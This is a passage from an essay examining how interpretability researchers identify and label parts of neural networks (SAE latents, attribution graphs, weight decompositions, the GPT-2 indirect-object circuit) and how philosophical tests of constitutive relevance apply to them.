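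Researchers can also label a latent by its effects. They can work out which tokens its direction makes more likely, or they can *steer* the model by adding or subtracting some of the direction, then read what the model writes.

The two methods can disagree because they depend on different weights. The earlier layers and the autoencoder determine what activates a latent, while the later layers determine how adding its direction changes the output. For example, if a latent is active whenever a text mentions discrimination, adding its direction could make the model's answers more biased, less biased or neither. Ronge and colleagues also cite researchers at Anthropic, who found that a latent's activation predicted the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate based on its influence on the output.

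A label describes a role function only if it identifies what a latent contributes to a mechanism. The label "mentions of coffee" doesn't, because it describes only what activates the latent. Many labels that look functional are claims about what a latent represents.

### A replication with coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues wanted to test two of Anthropic's claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that people can use those features to steer models. They couldn't access the internals of Anthropic's model, so they used the openly available Llama 3.1 8B. They took a ready-made SAE for each of its 32 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer and labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. They recorded where selected latents were active in short texts, then steered the model and compared its continuations of the same prompt. A steering coefficient set how strongly they amplified a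 latent, and negative values suppressed it.

The first example, a layer 18 latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label suggested. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. Steering with it at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Latents for regret, hypothetical phrasing and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

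Other latents had the wrong label. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, whose label mentioned exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" even in a passage about photography, and suppressing it there removed the word.

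Ronge and colleagues think, and it seems fair, that cases like "coff" undermine the claim to have found features that correspond to human concepts. But what activated this latent was consistent with what happened when they suppressed it, and only the label was wrong. A latent that tracks a string of letters could be as good a part of a mechanism as one that tracks a drink.

Steering sometimes had odd results. The unsteered model chose baseball as its favourite sport. Steering with a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and the model chose tennis only at a coefficient of 2. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every reported coefficient. Very strong steering can also damage the model's output, so a strange result may reflect the strength of the steering more than the latent's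 ordinary function.

The labels also distinguished latents poorly. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label. After they put the latents on a common scale, the latent with the matching label responded most strongly to only two of the five sets of terms. One of the others, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was mainly active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, and it didn't respond to "coffee" alone. A latent in another layer, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

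Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so we can't infer from their study what share of labels is wrong. They conclude that AI safety researchers should worry less about what a feature represents and more about how reliably they can predict the effects of changing it. They compare this to approving a drug for its effects on patients before anyone understands everything it does in the body. Their advice is sensible for controlling a model, but it doesn't help explain how the model produces its output.

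### Features as vehicles and features as contents

The word "feature" can refer to a property of the input, such as coffee, or to something inside the network that someone has connected with that property, perhaps wrongly. A "coffee feature" that activates on coffins makes sense only in the second use. Even people who use the word only in this second way define it differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. Ronge and colleagues use "feature" for a unit of an SAE. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is just a subspace, such as a line or a plane, in a network's representation space, and showing that it means anything takes further evidence.

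Whether premise 3 is true depends partly on how "feature" is defined. The definition of a subspace doesn't mention function, so anyone can specify a subspace without knowing what it does. But Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to a concept, so under their definition a direction with no relevant effect would not be a feature.

Distinguishing vehicle from content removes most of the confusion. As Williams and colleagues explain, vehicles interact causally with each other and eventually produce the output. Only the vehicle could be one of the network's parts, because coffee is not inside the network. "The coffee feature activates on coffins" means that a vehicle to which someone assigned the content *coffee* is active when the text mentions coffins. Either the vehicle's actual content is something else, such as the letters "coff", or the vehicle sometimes misrepresents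 its input. When several latents are labelled "references to coffee", someone has assigned the same content to several vehicles.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues list its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles among the candidates. The two ways of labelling a latent correspond to the first two. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition by Freiesleben that requires both. The item must be active when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the model's predictions. The pigeon latent seems to meet only the first condition, since it was active on "Racing Pigeon" but pushing it didn't make the model write about pigeons.

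According to Williams and colleagues, a vehicle has the function of carrying content, so calling something a vehicle makes a claim about its function. It is safer to call an SAE latent's direction a candidate vehicle until someone shows that the network uses it.

### Which items are entities and which are activities

The weights are the clearest entities in a trained network. They have fixed places in its design and keep their values from one input to the next. Those values determine what the network does with an activation, much as the charges on a sodium channel's helix determine how the channel responds to voltage. An attention head, understood as a set of weight matrices, is therefore an entity. Attending to an earlier token and copying information from it are activities of the head. An induction head is an entity named after one of its activities.

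Activations are harder to classify because they exist only while the network processes a particular input. Their short life doesn't rule them out as parts of a mechanism, since an enzyme and its target also stay together only briefly. We might compare an activation to messenger RNA, which one process makes and another uses. But RNA molecules remain separate objects when they mix, while the residual stream has just one list of numbers at each layer and token position, with no separate object for each latent. In the three-latent example, adding 5 of latent 3's direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, also adds $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ along latent 1's direction, $(1, 0)$.

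The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is a better comparison. Ion channels change the voltage and respond to it, so an explanation of the nerve impulse has to include it. But the voltage is a state of the cell, not one of its parts. By analogy, the residual stream at a given layer and position is the entity, and having a high value along the refusal direction is a state it can be in. The activities are writing along the direction, which some weights do, and reading from it, which others do.

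If this is right, calling the refusal feature a part is a little misleading, but an explanation that cites it can still be mechanistic. It would describe which weights put the residual stream into that state and which weights respond to it. Someone could also define "entity" broadly enough to include such states, which would make the dispute mostly about words. An SAE unit, by contrast, belongs to a separate network, which researchers could delete without changing the model.

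A circuit is a group of entities that, when operating, forms a mechanism or part of one. Researchers decide which heads belong to a circuit by removing or patching them and keeping those that matter for a task. Because this search selects heads by their function, premise 3 is closer to true of circuits than of latents. But it applies only to a head's membership in the circuit, since the head itself can still be identified by its layer and number.

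### Attribution graphs and the substitute model

Researchers can also build circuits from learned features instead of heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. In their cross-layer version, each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP blocks with these predictions gives a substitute model, whose units they call features.

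An *attribution graph* traces influence through the substitute for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active units, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The edge from a source unit $s$ to a target unit $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. For example, suppose that one source has activity 2 and connection strength 1.5, another has activity 1 and strength −0.5, and an error node contributes 0.2. The target then receives $3 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7$, which its threshold function turns into its own activity.

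Their first example is a prompt that names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then ends with an open bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote the right letters, and from those units to the answer.

The transcoder's training doesn't depend on acronyms or any other task, but function matters once the researchers build the graph. To keep the graph readable, they remove nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the amount of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They label the remaining units, mostly by hand, based on the inputs that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. They also group units that do the same job on this prompt. For example, three units respond to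 "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers group them here only because the word starts with D.

Ameisen and colleagues tested in several ways whether the graph describes the original model. When they ran the substitute by itself, their largest version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, and the original answered them correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. For the graphs, they add the error nodes and copy the attention patterns from the original, so the output matches exactly. This construction guarantees the match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

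Changing something inside the models is a better test. The researchers removed units in the original model and compared the effects on other units with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects after one layer pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

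Another test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, on the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the units for "ends in 6" changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the units for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding those interactions to the graphs.

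In another example, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps between units for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into units at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the merged graph would be unfaithful if the original model also builds up the signal step by step.

Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method. This makes it more likely that the graphs are reproducible, but their nodes are still in the substitute model. The input tokens and possible outputs belong to both models, but the transcoder units belong only to the substitute, since the original model has MLP neurons in their place. An error node marks a gap and is not a part of anything. A graph is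 best understood as a set of hypotheses about the original, each of which is right only if something in the original does what the node does in the substitute.

### Decomposing the weights

Another line of research avoids the substitute by dividing the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that researchers should look for a network's mechanisms in its weights because training encodes them there. The first method split the weights into large components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced its successor, which is more practical, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), because it uses much smaller components and learns which of them the network needs for each input.

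Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a small but complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave over, which training keeps small. Each piece reads how much of the direction $V_c$ is in its input and writes that amount of $U_c$. With $V = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $U = (1, 2)$, the input $(3, 4)$ gives a reading of 5 and an output of $(5, 10)$. The input $(4, -3)$ gives a reading of 0, so the piece contributes nothing.

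There are endless ways to divide a matrix like this. The method looks for simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any given input. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output. The method has to consider different combinations because the effects of two pieces can cancel out. If one piece raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method should count both as needed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers test random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

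Function is part of this search from the start, because the method evaluates pieces by whether the output depends on them. But this criterion is very general. It doesn't specify a task for any piece, and researchers work out what each piece does afterwards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for pieces that process a chosen set of data, so the investigator's interests play a larger role and the search takes much less computation.

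Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and found that the model needs an average of 205 at each token position. They report that the pieces tend to be active on coherent categories of input. In the attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads, so the divisions that matter for a computation may not be the divisions between heads, even though heads looked like the safest candidates for parts.

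The decomposition is far from perfect. With only $\Delta$ removed, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 82 percent of its training. When the researchers keep only the pieces that the method marks as needed, the model matches the original after just 8 to 12 percent of its training, depending on the threshold they use. The output holds up fairly well against a short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, but not against a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable, and they leave open whether a network of this kind has true underlying mechanisms.

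*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* says that components with the desired properties make up the network's "mechanisms". Here they would be called parts, since a mechanism also needs organisation and activity. They are better candidates for entities than the nodes of an attribution graph, because they belong to the original network and remain there between inputs.

### What is left of premise 3

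Premise 3 runs together how researchers find an item and how they name it. A more accurate version would be:

3′. Researchers usually name features and circuits for what activates them or what they bring about, and some methods also select them by their effects. But researchers can specify each one without using its functional name.

The original argument doesn't follow from 3′. Neurons, heads, directions and pieces of weight matrices all meet the first half of 2′, because they have properties that we can specify without mentioning their contribution. The second half is harder to meet, because those properties must also help explain how the item makes its contribution. For a piece of a weight matrix, $U_c$ and $V_c$ at least describe what it reads and writes. For a direction that an SAE or a probe found, researchers still have to find the weights involved.

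## How to test whether a labelled item is a working part

Researchers can specify an attention head, a direction or a piece of a weight matrix without using its functional name, but that doesn't make it a working part of a mechanism. Many of a network's attention heads may have little to do with refusing requests, just as many of a worm's cells have nothing to do with backing away from a touch on the head. *Constitutive relevance* is the relation that makes a part of a system a component in the mechanism for a given phenomenon. Philosophers have proposed experiments to establish it, and researchers can run versions of them on networks.

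### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability* in the book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). With $S$ and $\psi$ again standing for the system and its behaviour, and $X$ and $\varphi$ for the item and its activity, $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing if

1. $X$ is part of $S$,
2. some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing, and
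3. some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the example of a roundworm that reverses when something touches its head. If an experimenter disables a certain touch-sensitive neuron, the worm fails to reverse, and if the experimenter taps the worm's head to make it reverse, the neuron fires. Intervening on the suspected part helps to exclude side effects. For example, blood flow in the brain rises while people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing it.

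The account relies on James Woodward's notion of an *ideal intervention*, in which an experimenter tests whether one thing affects another by changing the first without affecting the second by any other route. But the worm's reversing consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so nobody can change the reversing without changing what some of them do. *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (Harinen 2018) argues that experiments that change the whole behaviour therefore violate the conditions for an ideal intervention. Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini concluded that the account is incoherent. The account also seems to make a whole the cause of its own parts, but as David Lewis pointed out, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to speak the first half of it.

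The same objection applies to networks. The process that takes a model from a request to a refusal consists of calculations in its layers, so an experimenter can't change the process without changing at least one of those calculations.

### A place between input and output

Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that parts and wholes don't cause each other, and they redescribe the experiments. They treat the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, and ends with an output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. Tapping the worm's head changes only the input. The experiments test whether the neuron lies *causally between* the tap and the reversal, which is what being a component means on their view.

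They give four conditions that together are enough to establish it. The last column of this table applies them to the refusal direction.

| Condition | Worm | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking $X$ while supplying the input alters the output | Silence the neuron, tap the head and watch for a reversal | Give a harmful request, remove the direction and count refusals |
| Stimulating $X$ produces the output | Pass current into the neuron and watch for a reversal | Give a harmless request, add the direction and count refusals |
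| $X$ is active when the input leads to the output | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Give a harmful request and record the activity along the direction when the model refuses |
| The activities in these experiments match in kind and overlap in size | Check that the current produces the kind of firing that a tap does | Check that the amount added is one that harmful requests also produce |

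The matching condition is needed because one word can describe different kinds of activity. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in bursts, while the experimenter makes it fire steadily at 80 pulses a second. Both count as "activation", but the steady firing could make the worm turn even if the bursts don't.

The revised test drops the separate requirement that $X$ be part of $S$. That requirement is still worth checking for networks, because the units of a sparse autoencoder would fail it.

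An item can fail the test and still be a component. Removing one kidney may leave the regulation of a person's body fluids unchanged, because the other kidney takes over. A bicycle won't work without the bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but stimulating the bracket won't drive the bicycle. A network's weights are more like the bracket than the spindle, because they stay the same whatever the input, so recording them during a refusal shows no response. The test therefore suits activations better than weights, even though weights are the clearest entities in a network.

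A rival approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may handle redundancy better. It counts an item as a component if the item is a non-redundant part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if other sets would also be sufficient. One kidney could then be a component because it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test never rules out an item as a component, so it can't identify explanations that include irrelevant parts. They also ask why the bracket should count as a component if gravity doesn't, since cycling depends on both. This problem is less serious for a network, because its design specifies the weights but not the power supply.

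Their most useful objection is a case in which an item passes all four parts of the test without ever carrying an effect from input to output. In a version of this case set in a made-up model, a harmful request always switches on a route $W$. Another item, $X$, behaves differently in three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | When $X$ is on | When the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always | When $W$ and $X$ are both on |
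| B | Only if an experimenter switches it on | When $X$ is on |
| C | Whenever the request is harmful | When $W$ is on |

Blocking $X$ in an A prompt stops the model from refusing a harmful request, and switching $X$ on in a B prompt makes the model refuse. In a C prompt, $X$ is on while the model refuses. The values of $X$ match throughout. But the request has no effect on $X$ in A and B prompts, and $X$ has no effect on the refusal in C prompts, so the request never affects the refusal *through* $X$.

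Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the circumstances fixed, holding the other route at the value it would have had anyway, and then varying the input. In this example, the output would never change. The problem affects refusal experiments in practice, because researchers remove a direction on one set of prompts and add it on another. They would learn more from pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible except in the harmfulness of the request.

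### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a whole behaviour through a language model, which was unusual at the time. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. The researchers gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A system can predict this indirect object by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

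Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name higher than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. The average *logit difference*, the gap between the two names' scores, was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as likely as "John".

Wang and colleagues used two main interventions. In a *knockout*, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps information about grammar. They avoided setting the output to zero because later parts of the network might depend on its usual average. In *path patching*, they replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the routes from that head to a chosen target. They then measured how far the logit difference fell.

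The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. Three heads directly raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and two lowered it. The researchers then looked for heads that affected where those three attended, then for heads that supplied information to the ones they had just found. They report 26 heads in seven groups but describe 23 individually.

| Group | Heads described | What the heads do in the example |
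|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 2 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous Token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
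| Induction | 2 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal where "John" occurred before |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers away from the *name* "John" or away from the *position* of the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that both signals matter, but position matters more. They also traced the position signal back to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. When they replaced those heads' outputs with ones that carried the wrong position, the fall in logit difference was at least 88 percent as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8 percent of that fall. This is much better evidence about the heads' role than a knockout, because it distinguishes between two functions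 the heads might have had.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to mislead the model. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence that repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account hadn't covered.

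The circuit has a large gap because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running normally throughout. Knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute when the MLP blocks are working, not the whole mechanism.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

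Wang and colleagues checked their circuit with three measures. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they knock out every head outside $C$.

*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

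$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. Imagine a model with two separate routes, either of which is enough for a score of 4. A researcher who finds only one route has a perfectly faithful circuit, since it scores 4 too. But after removing that route, the "circuit" scores 0 while the model still scores 4.

*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head $v$ in the circuit there should be a set $K$ of other heads such that

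$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the imaginary model, removing one head from a route makes no difference while the other route is working, but it lowers the score from 4 to 0 once the other route is gone.

The circuit did poorly on completeness. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups, and sets built one head at a time to maximize the mismatch. The random sets and whole groups gave small mismatches, but in the sets built to maximize it, the mismatch reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This shows that every head had some effect, but 1 percent is a low threshold.

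A simpler circuit, without the Backup or Negative Name Mover heads, was more faithful than the larger circuit, with a score within 0.1 of the full model's. But knocking out groups of heads made the simpler circuit fail in cases where the model still worked, so testing faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse account.

Later work has made the 87 percent harder to interpret. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads at particular token positions. It reports that measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to such choices. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adds that many circuits can be equally faithful, and cautions against treating circuits found by hand as the correct answer.

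The level of faithfulness required also affects the circuit's size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) searched for circuits for the same task, using 200 prompts and a graph of 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 connections. For the model without adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause errors), raising faithfulness beyond 85 to 90 percent took a much larger circuit. If this holds for the original circuit too, a fairly small set of parts accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, and many others each contribute a little.

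*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. It extends the circuit and evaluates it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. Checking the mistakes is sensible because a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of these prompts and explain none of its errors.

The same three measures raise similar problems for other tasks. For a model learning a task from examples in its prompt, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that keeping only 79 heads preserved about 60 percent of the model's margin. A random set of about the same size did roughly as badly as keeping no heads, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. But a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. Some of the omitted heads must have been reducing the model's performance, and an account of how the model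 behaves would have to include them. The paper acknowledges that its account departs from a sparse circuit.

### What an effect leaves open

The Backup Name Movers show why a small effect isn't good evidence that a part is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated the path patching and selected the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like Name Movers, two had attended equally to both names, one had attended mostly to the first "John" and copied it, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

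Path patching had found the Name Movers because it changed only their direct effect on the output, so other heads couldn't react. It therefore measures what a head contributes to an ordinary run, while a knockout, which lets other heads react, measures how the model does without that head. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which the amount of this self-repair varied between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed percentage. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to damage, but they didn't test this.

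It is less clear whether the backups belong in the mechanism. Completeness requires them, because it covers what the model would do after damage. Causal betweenness seems to exclude them when they aren't moving the name to the output, because then they don't carry the effect of the input. The two criteria no longer conflict once we specify what we want to explain. The backups are components of the mechanism by which the model compensates for losing its Name Movers, but they either aren't components of the mechanism by which it ordinarily picks the name or have a different role in it.

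A patch can also have a large effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when "Mary" comes first in the sentence and −1 when "John" does, but no later weight reads it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary input. A researcher patches the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from a "Mary" sentence, with activation $(1, 0)$, into a "John" sentence, with activation $(-1, 0)$. The amounts of the direction are 0.6 and −0.6, so the patch adds 1.2 of it:

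$$(-1, 0) + 1.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.28, 0.96).$$

The output changes from 0 to 0.96 because the patch creates a connection between the two entries that the direction combines. The first entry carries information about which name came first but doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the second entry, which doesn't carry that information. Patching *both* entries gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays at 0. The change to 0.96 therefore doesn't show that the model uses this direction to keep track of which name came first.

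Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, on the same name-choosing task, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They optimised a direction within one MLP layer so that patching it would push the model towards the other name. Patching that direction had a substantial effect, although patching all of the layer's activations had very little. Researchers can make the same comparison to check other patches. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, the patch may be using a dormant route.

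Steering raises a similar difficulty. Joad and colleagues found that many distinct directions can make a model refuse, so successfully steering with one of them doesn't show that the model relies on it when it refuses without steering. Joshi and colleagues say that such an experiment supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

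The matching condition helps here. Suppose that activity along a direction ranges from 0 to 6 on ordinary prompts, and that a later unit computes $\max(0, a - 10)$ from this activity $a$, so the unit is off on every ordinary prompt. Steering the activity up to 15 gives the unit a value of 5, and if the unit promotes words such as "sorry", the model will start to refuse. The direction can therefore cause refusals, but through a route that plays no part in ordinary ones. Researchers can avoid mistaking this route for part of the ordinary mechanism by first recording the activity on ordinary prompts and then keeping the intervention within that range. This wouldn't expose the dormant route in the previous example, where the activity was already within its ordinary range.

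### From information to organisation

Hu and colleagues divide the step from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism into several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. They first caution that the method used to corrupt a prompt or score an answer can change the results. They also advise researchers to treat the choice of item as a hypothesis, because a neuron that responds to one thing may matter less than a pattern across many neurons. Experiments at both scales can show which matters.

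A probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, such as the position of the first "John" in the name task.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove or change it and check whether later computation changes as expected. As in models, information that can be decoded from the human brain isn't always used. Scientists can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

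**Role.** Researchers then have to state what operation the item performs and derive predictions that would be false if it performed a different one. The predictions should cover where and when the effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay about the same. The experiment comparing a wrong position with a different name tests predictions of this kind.

**Organisation.** Knowing the role of each item doesn't settle how the roles depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice waiting to make a movement, in which neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex maintain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the pattern alone, the two might be redundant, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern was disturbed but soon recovered, whereas when they silenced both,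 it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could therefore maintain the pattern and, through the connection between them, restore it in the other.

An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have concluded that that side didn't matter much. Someone who knocks out only the Name Movers could make the same mistake. In both cases, the remedy is to remove the suspected substitutes as well, separately and together.

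Hu and colleagues don't intend these inferences as a checklist to complete in order. Evidence about organisation may show that the original item was a poor choice, in which case researchers have to start again with a different one. They also recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. This seems right, though it means that a circuit diagram is never quite finished. (Other methods test a whole proposed algorithm against a network at once.)

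### What a functional label has to predict

If researchers chose a "refusal direction" because it raises refusals, showing that it raises refusals doesn't test the label. To test whether the label describes the direction's role, they must use it to predict results that played no part in choosing the direction. For any labelled item, the predictions should cover what will activate it, what it will change downstream, and what it will leave alone, in enough detail that an experiment could prove them wrong.

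The label "Name Mover" passes this test. Wang and colleagues picked out the three heads because they directly raised the score of the right name. A head could do this without copying anything, for example by lowering the score of whichever name occurs twice. If these heads copy the name they attend to, as the label implies, more attention to "John" should mean more output in favour of "John", even though "John" is the wrong answer. The correlation between attention to a name and output in its favour was above 0.81.

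Wang and colleagues also tested the weights. They took the activations for individual names after the first MLP block, applied a head's weights to them as if the head were attending fully to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them more than 95 percent of the time for all three Name Movers, and less than 20 percent of the time for an average head. This result meets the second half of 2′, because properties of the weights help explain how the heads make their contribution.

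"Induction head" doesn't describe what two of the other heads contribute to this task, although they pass the standard test for induction heads on repeated random tokens. In the example, copying in the same way would mean predicting "went", which wouldn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". The later heads instead use the position of the first "John", which they get from these two heads. The label correctly describes what the two heads can do and where they attend, but someone who relied on it would expect the copied token to matter. "Pointer to the earlier occurrence" would be a better name for their role here, though Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how the heads produce that pointer.

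## What follows when several decompositions fit equally well

Two researchers can divide the same network into different parts and both make correct predictions about every experiment they try. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers, $(u, v)$, and that the output is $2u + v$. Ana says that the parts are $u$ and $v$. Ben prefers

$$p = u + v, \qquad q = u - v,$$

and says that the output is $1.5p + 0.5q$. If the layer holds $(3, 1)$, Ana calculates $6 + 1 = 7$. Ben has $p = 4$ and $q = 2$, so he also gets $6 + 1 = 7$.

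Intervening on the layer doesn't help us choose between the two decompositions. Raising $u$ by 1 and leaving $v$ alone raises the output by 2. Ben describes this as raising both $p$ and $q$ by 1, and he predicts a rise of $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$. Raising $p$ by 2 and leaving $q$ alone means raising both $u$ and $v$ by 1, and the predicted rise is 3 under either decomposition. The predictions will match for every change to this layer, because the two decompositions describe the same changes in different coordinates.

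Facts about the rest of the network could favour one pair. Suppose that an earlier unit responds to French text and adds the same amount to $u$ and $v$, while another responds to questions and adds to $u$ the amount it subtracts from $v$. French then changes only $p$ and questions change only $q$, so each of Ben's parts carries one kind of information, while each of Ana's carries a mixture. But if the next step applies a threshold function to $u$ and $v$ separately, as happens with neurons, that favours Ana's pair. A network could have both features, in which case the evidence would conflict.

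### Matching an algorithm to a network

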